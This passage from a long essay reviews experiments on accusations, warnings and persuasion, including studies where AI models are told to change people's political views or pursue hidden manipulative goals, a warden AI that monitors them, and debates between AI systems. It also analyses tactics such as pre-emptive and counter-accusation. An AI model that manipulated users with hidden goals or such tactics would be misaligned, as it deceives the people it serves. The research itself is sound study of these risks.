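The figures from their Study 2 illustrate the incentive. If only B accuses, trust in B rises by about 0.6 points and trust in A falls by about 0.6, leaving A about 1.2 points behind. If A accuses B in return and the effects add up, both are back where they started. The arbiter might instead give neither system credit for accusing, since both have a motive to do it, but still trust each less for being accused. Both would then end up about 0.6 points lower. Either way, A catches up with B by accusing back. These sums are only an illustration, because in the experiment the accused really had cheated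 and the accuser was not his rival.

Research on abuse provides some evidence about counter-accusations. Harsey and Freyd (2020), in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, studied people who respond to an accusation by denying it, attacking the accuser's credibility and claiming to be the real victim. In their first experiment, 316 students read a short factual summary of a violent incident between dating partners, followed by an account from each partner. The abuser used these tactics in the account some students read, but accepted responsibility and showed remorse in the account others read.

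The counter-accusation made both the abuser and the victim less believable. On a scale from 0 to 3, the abuser scored 1.40 instead of 2.15, and the victim scored 2.01 instead of 2.42. It also shifted some of the blame onto the victim. This resembles the case where both sides lose trust. However, the abuser in the comparison case was remorseful and largely confirmed the victim's story, so some of the difference in the victim's believability may come from losing that confirmation rather than from the attack.

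Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*. In their first experiment, 600 people read a news report about a male student accused of sexual assault, who denied it in every version. When the report also called him a victim of false allegations, support for him averaged 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.35 when it called nobody a victim. Support for him did not differ reliably between reports in which he made this claim himself and reports in which a friend made it, so readers apparently did not discount the claim because it served his interests. Support for his accuser fell from 4.37 to 4.08, which was not a statistically reliable change, and remained well above support for him.

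In the second experiment, however, with 602 people, a man accused a woman, and calling her a victim of false allegations barely changed support for her. People also bring strong views about violence and gender to cases like these that they would not bring to a dispute over a supply contract. The findings suggest that an obviously self-interested counter-accusation can work, but they are weak evidence of how strongly it would affect the bakery owner.

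### More doubtful or more accurate?

Accusations help the bakery owner only if they make her better at telling true claims from false ones. Rucker and Pratkanis describe a 1984 experiment by Toris and DePaulo in which people interviewed others who were either lying or telling the truth about their personalities. Interviewers who had been warned of possible deception thought more people were lying, but they were no better at detecting the lies.

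Signal detection theory separates these two outcomes. It assumes that a listener finds each claim more or less credible and accepts it if its credibility is above some threshold. True claims seem more credible on average, but some false claims seem more credible than some true ones, so she makes mistakes wherever she sets the threshold. Discrimination is how much more credible true claims seem to her than false ones, on average. Response bias is her general readiness to believe or doubt claims, which depends on where she sets the threshold.

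If she accepts a share H of the true claims and a share F of the false claims, her discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(70%) is about 0.52. Her response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative if she leans towards belief and positive if she leans towards doubt.

Suppose a listener accepts 70 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones before a warning, and 50 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones after it.

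| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 70% | 50% |
| False claims accepted | 50% | 30% |
| Correct judgements, if half the claims are true | 60% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.26 | +0.26 |

The listener has only become more doubtful, rejecting as many extra true claims as false ones. An experimenter who tested her only on false claims would report a success, because she now believes far fewer of them. Her accuracy falls from 66 to 54 percent if 80 percent of the claims she hears are true, but rises from 54 to 66 percent if only 20 percent are true.

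The bakery owner, however, has to choose between two conflicting claims rather than judge one at a time. If one is true and the other false, and she picks the one that seems more credible, a d′ of 0.52 means she will be right about 64 percent of the time. A warning that makes both claims seem less credible by the same amount doesn't change her choice.

An accusation from one side, by contrast, targets only one of the claims. Suppose B's accusation lowers the credibility of A's claim by 0.52 standard deviations, as far as the threshold moved in the table. She is then right 77 percent of the time when B's answer is correct, but only 50 percent of the time when A's is. If each is correct equally often, her average accuracy is about a percentage point lower than without the accusation. If A accuses B just as effectively, the two effects cancel and her accuracy returns to 64 percent. In this model,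 an accusation improves her choices only if it lowers the credibility of wrong claims more than that of correct ones.

### Forewarning and inoculation

People resist persuasion more when they expect it. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over their lives what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. A shopper may enjoy a salesman's compliment, for example, until she realises he compliments everyone who tries on a coat.

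This knowledge protects people from unwanted influence, but it doesn't necessarily help them judge what is true, since the salesman's coat may be the best one in the shop. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1977 that people who knew a persuasive message was coming used the time before it to think of counterarguments. Someone who prepares objections before hearing an argument may resist a sound argument as readily as a bad one. Knowing that A is trying to persuade her also doesn't help the bakery owner choose between A and B, because B is trying to persuade her too, as an honest lawyer would.

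Inoculation, a more ambitious treatment, works by analogy with a vaccine. It shows people a weakened example of a misleading argument or technique and explains what is wrong with it, so that they can resist stronger versions later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using the method to teach people about AI and reviews some of the evidence. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that the resistance extended to arguments the treatment had not mentioned. In a field experiment, researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. In the game *Bad News*, players learn the techniques by using them to produce misinformation.

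Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves discrimination. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings of news items, which mix discrimination with response bias. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that, when the true and false items were comparable, the games had made players more inclined to call everything false but had not improved their discrimination. In a later meta-analysis, Almog Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection theory to a larger set of inoculation experiments. They found that inoculation improved people's discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and did not simply make them more doubtful.

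The choice of test items probably explains some of the disagreement. If the false headlines use emotional language and the true ones are sober, people who have learned to spot emotional language will sort them well. That skill is less useful when true claims are also written emotionally. A reader who could identify every trick in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates might still have named the wrong suspect, because the side accusing the real culprit sometimes used manipulation.

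### Labels and warnings about AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested "AI-generated" labels on a small number of AI-written messages about public policy and concluded that the labels were unlikely to make the messages much more or less persuasive. One possible reason is that people find such messages logical and well supported, whoever they think wrote them. A label also doesn't give readers a reason to think that anyone is misleading them.

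A warning about motives does more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Some of them first read a short notice explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

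In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which way the model would argue. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48 percent. This was roughly two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far. Learning which way the model would argue made no detectable difference beyond the effect of the general warning.

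The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. But their data can't show that people got better at telling manipulation from good advice. The questions were matters of political opinion with reasonable arguments on both sides, so there were no correct answers to score people against. Every participant also talked to a model whose task was to persuade them rather than inform them, so the study couldn't reveal whether the warning would have made people equally resistant to good advice. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

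*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) did include honest advice. Each of its 120 participants made four decisions with the help of an AI system: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and which files to let a coding assistant open. The system had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate, and simply helped in the other two. For some participants, a second AI system, the "warden", read along and sent them private warnings when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block messages and never communicated with the first system.

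The manipulative system got its way 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent of the time with it, a drop of 35 percentage points. The warden also made people less likely to reach the appropriate decision with an honest system, but only by 8.6 points. This is much better than a general increase in doubt, which would have hurt the honest system about as much as the manipulative one. If resisting a manipulator and following good advice matter equally, these figures imply that the warden does more good than harm as long as at least one conversation in five is manipulative. A user whose AI system is nearly always honest might be better off without it.

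However, it was mainly the warden that distinguished the honest systems from the manipulative ones, while the participants acted on its advice. They rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and some followed it when it was wrong. In the hiring task, it too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. In the investment task, it portrayed an honest adviser's focus on average returns as possible manipulation, which reinforced some participants' existing worries about losses. When people trust a warner in this way, their judgments are only as accurate as the warner's.

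### Warnings from a neutral party and from a rival

In both experiments, the warning came from someone with no stake in the answer. Orchinik and Rand did not care whether participants came to favour denser housing, and the warden had no candidate of its own. Both gave sincere warnings, and nobody warned participants against Orchinik and Rand or the warden.

The bakery owner's warnings come from the two systems competing to persuade her. When B warns her about A, it is also arguing that the clause binds her until the end of the term. A researcher's notice about AI persuasion would apply to both systems and leave her choice between them about the same, whereas B's warning applies only to A. Even a fully accurate warning can mislead her if B uses the same methods and doesn't say so.

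The bakery owner could discount B's warning because of B's motive. Rucker and Pratkanis's results suggest that she wouldn't discount it enough, since the accusation in their experiment helped Player B even among students who already suspected him. The accused man in Flusberg and colleagues' experiment also gained support by speaking for himself. But the hypocritical accuser in Kennedy and Schweitzer's experiment gained nothing, and if the bakery owner has read similar warnings from both systems, she may treat them all as sales talk. None of these experiments compared the same warning from a neutral source and a rival, so they don't show how large the discount would be.

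Persuaders also tend to answer a rival's warning. In the warden experiment, the adviser could not see the warden's messages, so participants never had to choose between the warden's claim that the adviser was steering them and the adviser's claim that the warden was paranoid. If the adviser could have replied, some participants might have ignored good warnings, and others might have learned that a warning was mistaken.

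### "They will tell you I am lying"

One side can also accuse the other in advance. Suppose A writes to the bakery owner, "If you show this to B, it will tell you that I am lying." She shows it to B, and B replies that A has misread the clause and is telling her what she wants to hear. A's prediction has come true, so A seems to understand B well, and B's denial looks like part of the scheme A described.

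The prediction was almost certain to come true, since an honest B would object because A was wrong, and a manipulative B would object in order to win. B's objection therefore doesn't help her decide which kind of system B is.

A's warning is harmful because it changes how she treats whatever B says next. B's objection would otherwise have given her a reason to reread the clause, but now she may count the objection as evidence against B, and a longer or more forceful one may look even more suspicious. If B says nothing, A's reading goes unchallenged. An honest B therefore has no good reply unless it can point to something she can check. The warning also favours whichever system she consults first.

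Harsey and Freyd's second experiment shows how such a warning might work. They gave 360 students a woman's account of a sexual assault and the accused man's reply, in which he denied it, said she had made it up to protect her reputation, and complained about the damage to his own. Two-thirds of the students also read an explanation of how people accused of bad behaviour may use a tactic of denying it, attacking their accuser's credibility and claiming to be the true victim. Of the students who read the explanation, 74 percent thought the man had used the tactic. As a group, these readers found him less believable than the other students did, by about a third of a point on a four-point scale, and the woman slightly more believable. Fifty-eight percent of the readers wanted him punished, compared with 44 percent of the other students.

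The researchers had written the man as guilty, so the explanation moved students in the right direction. But they did not test a version with a false accusation. An innocent man would probably also deny the assault, say that his accuser was lying and complain about his reputation, and the same explanation could have made his truthful reply look like a tactic. Harsey and Freyd acknowledge that they don't know whether guilty people respond this way more often than innocent ones. The explanation also came from a neutral source. If the woman had given it herself, it would have been a pre-emptive warning, and students could not have told from the man's reply whether her warning was fair.

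The tone of a denial can count against an innocent person too. *Anger Damns the Innocent* reports six studies in which people, including professional fraud investigators and auditors, wrongly took a suspect's anger at an accusation as a sign of guilt. The bakery owner should learn even less from the tone of a chatbot's denial, because the chatbot's developer can train it to answer every accusation calmly.

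Pre-emptive warnings can also be fair. A good lawyer might tell her, "The supplier will say that you are bound for three years, and here is why that's wrong." Unlike A's warning, this states the opponent's argument and answers it, so she can check the answer against the contract. A could do the same by writing, "B will say that I left out the last sentence of the clause, but that sentence applies only to suppliers." If she finds that the sentence applies to both parties, she will know that A was wrong, even though A predicted the objection.

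## What happened when paid experts argued and one had reason to lie?

Boudreau and McCubbins gave participants mathematics problems and let them hear from two experts, one of whom profited when participants chose wrongly. Unlike the questions in most experiments on accusations and warnings, these problems had right answers, so the researchers could count how often people chose correctly. Their experiments are among the closest to the bakery owner's situation, though the experts decided for themselves whether to accuse each other.

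The 324 participants were students at a large public university. They answered problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, each with two possible answers and a limit of sixty seconds. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong answer lost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. A control group worked alone. In the other sessions, the experimenter picked two students at random before each problem to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the rest of the group "a" or "b", and was free to lie.

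The friendly expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The hostile expert's payoffs were the reverse. With the usual eleven listeners, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The listeners knew that one expert was friendly and the other hostile, but not which. They couldn't judge by voice or manner, because everyone sat behind partitions and the experimenter passed on the answers. New experts usually took over for the next problem, so nobody could build up a reputation.

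In some sessions the experts also argued. The first gave an answer and a reason, the second saw both and responded, and they continued until each had taken three turns. They could choose from a short menu of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own. They could also repeat themselves or stay silent, but they couldn't change their answers. The listeners then read a transcript and had sixty seconds to decide. Giving a reason was free in one version and cost the expert $1 each time in another.

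### What the reasons added

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) examines which listeners benefited and on which problems. It divides listeners at the median SAT mathematics score and classes a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table gives the paper's estimates of average earnings per problem. Listeners gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one, so an average of $0.09 means 18 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 problems.

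| What listeners had to go on | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Two bare answers | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Answers with free reasons | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Answers with reasons at $1 each | $0.24 | $0.35 | $0.41 | $0.12 |

Bare answers made little difference to either group of listeners, but free reasons raised both groups' earnings by 18 cents a problem. This is encouraging for the bakery owner because the listeners still didn't know which expert was friendly, and the hostile expert could invent a reason.

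Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude that the exchange of reasons closed the gap between less and more skilled listeners, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But with free reasons the difference was 7 cents, the same as in the control group, where it was significant. The estimates for the reason-giving sessions are just less precise. A safer conclusion is that free reasons helped both groups about equally.

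The difficulty of the problem mattered more, and the arguments helped most on easy problems, where people needed the least help. Listeners who read free reasons earned $0.45 out of a possible $0.50 on easy problems. On hard ones they earned $0.12, better than the control group's $0.02 but no better than the $0.13 earned by listeners who saw only the answers.

Boudreau and McCubbins think the result on hard problems was probably poor either because most listeners could not follow the exchange or because the experts stopped giving reasons and merely accused each other of lying. The second possibility concerns the bakery owner most directly, but it is a conjecture. They did not test it by, for example, comparing the number of accusations in the transcripts for easy and hard problems.

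Even a count of the accusations would leave some doubt about whether they caused wrong answers. An expert who can't explain a hard problem may resort to accusations, so accusations and wrong answers could occur together even if the accusations did no harm. To find out, an experimenter would have to add accusations to some transcripts and leave them out of others.

The experts' limited understanding may also explain the result. They were students like everyone else, and although they knew which answer was correct, on a hard problem the friendly expert may not have known why. She could have picked a wrong reason from the menu, and a careful listener might then have rejected both the reason and the right answer. If so, the result is weaker evidence about disputes in which the honest side understands the subject well.

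### Why listeners did well when the experts agreed

The hostile expert sometimes told the truth even when there was no penalty for lying. In *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, Boudreau (2007) ran a smaller version of the experiment with 144 students and recorded the experts' bare answers to twelve problems. The friendly expert told the truth on ten problems and the hostile expert on three, so they can have agreed on the right answer at most three times.

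In the larger experiment, when experts gave answers without explanations, almost all the benefit came from cases where both answers were true. Boudreau and McCubbins estimate that hearing two true answers was worth about 25 cents a problem and raised the chance of a correct choice by 37 percentage points. In the remaining cases, where the experts nearly always contradicted each other, listeners earned 1.5 cents less than people working alone, a difference well within the range of chance.

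The listeners seem to have assumed that when both experts gave the same answer, it must be true. They had no theoretical grounds for this, but it was a good rule in practice because both experts lied about the same problem only twice in the bare-answer sessions.

The rule was no use once the experts could give reasons. In those sessions the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so their answers always conflicted. Boudreau and McCubbins don't explain why the hostile experts stopped volunteering the truth. Perhaps a lie seemed more worthwhile when they had three chances to defend it.

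The gain from reasons is more impressive than the averages suggest, because the experts who gave free reasons always contradicted each other. Listeners who read those reasons were still about 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. For listeners who saw only bare answers, the increase was 14 points, which was not statistically reliable and depended on the experts sometimes agreeing. The comparison on hard problems may also understate the benefit of reasons. The $0.13 for bare answers includes cases where the experts agreed, whereas the $0.12 for free reasons comes entirely from conflicts. Neither paper gives separate earnings for hard problems on which bare answers conflicted, so reasons may have helped there too.

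A newer experiment found the same contrast between agreement and conflict. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) describes a game played by 192 students in Italy in groups of three, each with two senders and an arbiter. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and the arbiter had to say whether it was positive or negative. Both senders knew the number, and each told the arbiter a number, which could be false. Whatever the true number was, one sender profited if the arbiter chose positive and the other if she chose negative, and she knew which was which. A false report cost the sender more the further it was from the truth.

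When the two reports had the same sign, arbiters chose correctly 95 percent of the time. When the signs conflicted, they were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance. These figures imply that the reports had the same sign in slightly more than half of the rounds. The penalty probably explains much of this agreement, because when the number was far from zero, the sender on the wrong side would have had to pay for a very large lie to report the opposite sign.

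Albertazzi and colleagues also ran sessions in which only one of the two senders could report. Arbiters in those sessions were right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent when they heard both senders. The second sender therefore barely improved accuracy on average, while the senders' total spending on false reports roughly doubled. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found a similar result when lying was free. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the advisers were competing.

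In both experiments, the advisers could send only a number or a similar message, without any argument for it. The bakery owner would be in the same position as those arbiters if her two systems had answered only "you can leave" and "you can't". But she also has their reasons, and the contract to check them against.

### Penalties and checks

Boudreau and McCubbins also tried to discourage lying. In some sessions, both experts knew they would lose $15, $5 or $1 for a false answer, and the listeners knew it too.

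Each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one was worth $1 to the hostile expert, because he gained 50 cents instead of losing 50 cents. With eleven listeners, he could gain at most $11 by lying, so a $15 penalty would leave him worse off even if everyone believed him. With a $5 penalty, lying was profitable if he misled more than five listeners, and with a $1 penalty, if he misled more than one.

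In other sessions, the experimenter checked the experts' answers and silently replaced any false ones before passing them on. She did this either on every problem or on about half of them, chosen by rolling a die. Some versions also fined experts $1 or $2 if the check caught them lying. The next table compares the experts' truthfulness before any correction with that in the bare-answer sessions, and the listeners' accuracy with that of the control group.

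| Rule for the experts | Increase in truthful answers (percentage points) | Increase in listeners' correct answers (percentage points) | Earnings on easy problems | Earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty | 44 | 56 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| $5 penalty | 45 | 50 | $0.50 | $0.34 |
| $1 penalty | 41 | 51 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Every answer checked | 22 (not significant) | 54 | $0.45 | $0.38 |
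| Every answer checked, $1 penalty | 46 | 58 | $0.53 | $0.42 |
| Every answer checked, $2 penalty | All answers truthful | 60 | $0.55 | $0.53 |
| Half checked | 5 (not significant) | 23 | $0.50 | −$0.09 |
| Half checked, $1 penalty | 41 | 46 | $0.35 | $0.43 |
| Half checked, $2 penalty | 35 | 40 | $0.45 | $0.14 |

The small penalties made experts about as truthful as the large one. This is surprising because a hostile expert facing a $1 penalty could often have expected to profit from lying about a hard problem. Checking alone had less effect on what the experts said, probably because lying carried no penalty.

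Some of the earnings figures are above $0.50, the most anyone could earn on average, because they come from a statistical model that adds up separate estimated effects without applying that limit. The results for half-checked answers are harder to explain. On hard problems, listeners appear to have lost 9 cents on average without a penalty, earned 43 cents with a $1 penalty, and only 14 cents with a $2 penalty.

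The rules don't explain the loss of 9 cents well. On about half the problems, the check should have given listeners the correct answer twice. A listener who followed matching answers and left the problem blank whenever the experts disagreed would have earned about 25 cents, provided the experts rarely told the same lie. The truthfulness estimates rest on 492 expert statements across eleven conditions, an average of about 45 per condition. The conditions also used different subsets of the problems, so a few unusual problems or experts could have had a large effect. The general finding that penalties helped is more trustworthy than any ranking of the individual rules.

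Listeners also made mistakes when they had no reason to. When the experimenter checked every answer but did not fine liars, both experts always gave the right answer, yet less skilled listeners earned only $0.26 a problem and more skilled ones $0.32. A quiz beforehand had shown that nearly all of them understood the rules. In conversations afterwards, those who had behaved strangely said they were bored, had made a mistake, or wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins compare this with an earlier study that paid people for predicting heads in a coin toss, whatever the result. They predicted heads only 86 percent of the time. So listeners' errors in an experiment are not all failures to detect a lie. In Boudreau's smaller version, however, listeners earned the full $0.50 when the experimenter checked every answer and fined liars $2.

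Boudreau and McCubbins also report that listeners gained less from two true answers with a $5 or $1 penalty than without one, and suggest that the penalties changed what listeners assumed about the experts. This surprising result may come from a misreading of the statistics, as they seem to have mistaken the difference between two conditions for the whole effect in one of them. Adding up the terms in their regression gives a benefit of about 25 cents without a penalty, 23 cents with the $5 penalty and 19 cents with the $1 penalty. These figures suggest that listeners trusted matching answers about equally in all three conditions.

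### Honest experts or better judgement?

Penalties and reasons both raised listeners' earnings, but they worked differently. A penalty mainly changed what the experts said. If the hostile expert tells the truth, both experts give the same answer, and the listener can follow it without understanding the problem or deciding whom to believe. This is probably why penalties helped so much on hard problems. Checking every answer had the same effect even when the experts kept lying, because the experimenter removed the lies.

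The conflict remained when the experts gave reasons. The hostile expert lied every time, so any improvement over the control group had to come from how listeners used what they read. For example, a listener who couldn't solve a problem herself might still notice an error in one expert's calculation. Listeners became better at telling the honest expert from the lying one, but this gain shrank on hard problems, where such errors are harder to notice.

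The bakery owner's two systems have already contradicted each other, so she has missed the main benefit of a penalty. If she knew that both systems faced a severe penalty, she could suspect an honest misreading of the clause rather than a lie. She would then worry less about manipulation, but she would still have to work out which system had misread the clause. The sessions with free reasons are therefore the best guide to her position, and which of their results applies to her depends on whether she finds the clause easy or hard.

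### Differences from a real dispute

All the listeners were students, and even the "less skilled" group was not especially weak at mathematics. That group's SAT mathematics scores ranged from 450 to 660, and a 660 was higher than 87 percent of scores nationally. People with less mathematical training might have gained less from the experts' reasons or found more of the problems hard.

Albertazzi and colleagues point out that listeners also had their own ideas about each problem, which the experimenters did not measure. A student who was almost sure of the answer, for example, could use it to identify the liar. Without knowing what each listener already believed, nobody can calculate what an ideal arbiter would have concluded from the same testimony.

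The stakes were 50 cents, and listeners had one minute to read up to six reasons and decide. The bakery owner has far more to lose and can spend an evening with her contract. More time might improve results on hard problems, particularly if listeners failed because they couldn't follow the exchange quickly enough. It would help less if the exchange contained only accusations.

She also lacks some of the listeners' advantages. They knew that exactly one expert wanted them to be right, that both had seen the correct answer, and how much each stood to gain. Her two systems may both be unreliable, or both be trying to help. The experiments also show little about how experts behave with practice, since most experts changed from one problem to the next. *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012) found that competition reduced people's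 reluctance to lie as they played repeatedly. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives exaggerated more and more over time. Hostile experts with more experience might therefore volunteer the truth less often, and listeners would then hear fewer matching answers.

The list of ready-made reasons could have made the task easier, because the friendly expert could pick a correct explanation she might not have found herself, or harder, because the hostile expert didn't have to invent a false one. A student who chooses from a short list or writes a line of his own is a weak stand-in for an AI system that can argue plausibly and in detail for either reading of a termination clause.

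## How often do people pick the right side in a debate between AI systems?

In experiments published between 2023 and 2026, people who read a debate between two AI systems picked the right side 54 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The highest figures come from debates about a story hidden from the readers, in which software verified each side's quotations. The lowest come from debates about science in which the two sides could offer only assertions. The bakery owner's dispute falls between these, because she can check the systems' quotations from her contract but not most of what they tell her about the law.

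### Debates about a hidden story

In the first experiments, short debates did not make arbiters more accurate, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and then a two-turn version with the same result. People wrote the arguments in both experiments, and the questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One possible reason for the result is that a side that speaks only once can't answer the other, so the arbiter never sees which claims hold up against objections.

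In a 2023 New York University experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could continue a debate for as long as they found it useful. Nineteen participants, twelve of them from the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. When people argued both sides, judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates. They were right in 74 percent of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. The researchers estimate that even someone who knew the story thoroughly would have matched the official answers only about 92.5 percent of the time, because some of those answers were debatable.

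Debate did not produce the same benefit when GPT-4, then a new model, did the arguing. Arbiters were right in 78 percent of 87 debates between two copies of it and in 80 percent of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 used evidence poorly. In debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35 percent of what it quoted was repetition. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the arbiter 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time. Arbiters did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended a wrong one, perhaps because they could never be sure it was telling the truth.

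Arbiters in the GPT-4 debates were right nearly four times in five, but they averaged −1.20 on the scoring formula from the first section. They would have scored −1 by stopping immediately at fifty-fifty. The penalty for prolonging the debate lowered their average by at most 0.19, so even without it they would have done no better than fifty-fifty, because they were so confident when they were wrong.

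AI debaters did help in the next experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argue for three rounds about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. Software showed quotations in green if they matched the story and in yellow if they didn't.

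The 21 arbiters were paid, fluent English speakers with weeks of practice. The researchers chose them from a group of 30 for agreeing with the others and explaining their answers well, which turned out to favour the most accurate people too. In the main test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent after a consultancy. In a separate test on 24 different questions, arbiters who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Letting arbiters question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

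Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict. In 67 percent of the debates that went wrong, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, in 26 percent it had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25 percent the arbiter had misread or overlooked something. In consultancies, 74 percent of the errors occurred because the arbiter failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant that was avoiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

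These results suggest that an opponent helps more as the debaters improve. People did worse when a weaker model, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, argued both sides. But the models were also reluctant to lie. A model assigned the wrong answer would sometimes concede, which made judging trivial, so the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to make this rarer. In a real dispute, the system that is wrong may believe its own answer and so have no such reluctance.

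### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions before they read a debate. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Of the 68, 34 held mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those.

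GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies, citing reference documents that the researchers had given it. Each session had three rounds, and arbiters could ask questions. They judged each claim before and after the session.

| Arbiters | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
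| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate helped people with mainstream views most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are the differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could also be due to chance.

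When a single AI consultant argued against an answer that the arbiter had initially got right, only 49 percent of arbiters still had it right at the end, and only 40 percent of those with mainstream views did. Adding an opponent offered some protection. Arbiters with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancies but only 9 percent of debates.

The comparison with consultancy depends heavily on the rule that the consultant is wrong about half the time. Arbiters ended up right in 84 percent of sessions where the consultant was right and 37 percent where it was wrong, according to a calculation from the paper's figures. If those rates held, people would be about as accurate with a consultant that was right 70 percent of the time as they were with the debates. Their accuracy would rise to 79 percent if the consultant was right 90 percent of the time.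 For everyday questions, a single chatbot that is usually right may therefore serve people better than a debate.

The bakery owner can't take much comfort from this, because her two systems have already disagreed. Suppose each is right about nine contract questions in ten. When they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so each is right half the time. The same is true of any two equally reliable systems, however good they are, and the experimenters set up their debates with the same even odds.

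### Unfamiliar science with nothing to check

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues dropped the hidden text and the quotation checks. The researchers recruited 507 people online, each of whom judged one question, though their results tables cover only 493. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words, relying on knowledge from their training. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

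One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The system defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. An arbiter who had never heard of Concorde had no document to settle the fact and had to decide which system to believe.

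Before the debate, participants said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build reliable ones. Where necessary, the researchers removed people at random from the larger group to make the two sides roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

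| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
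| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

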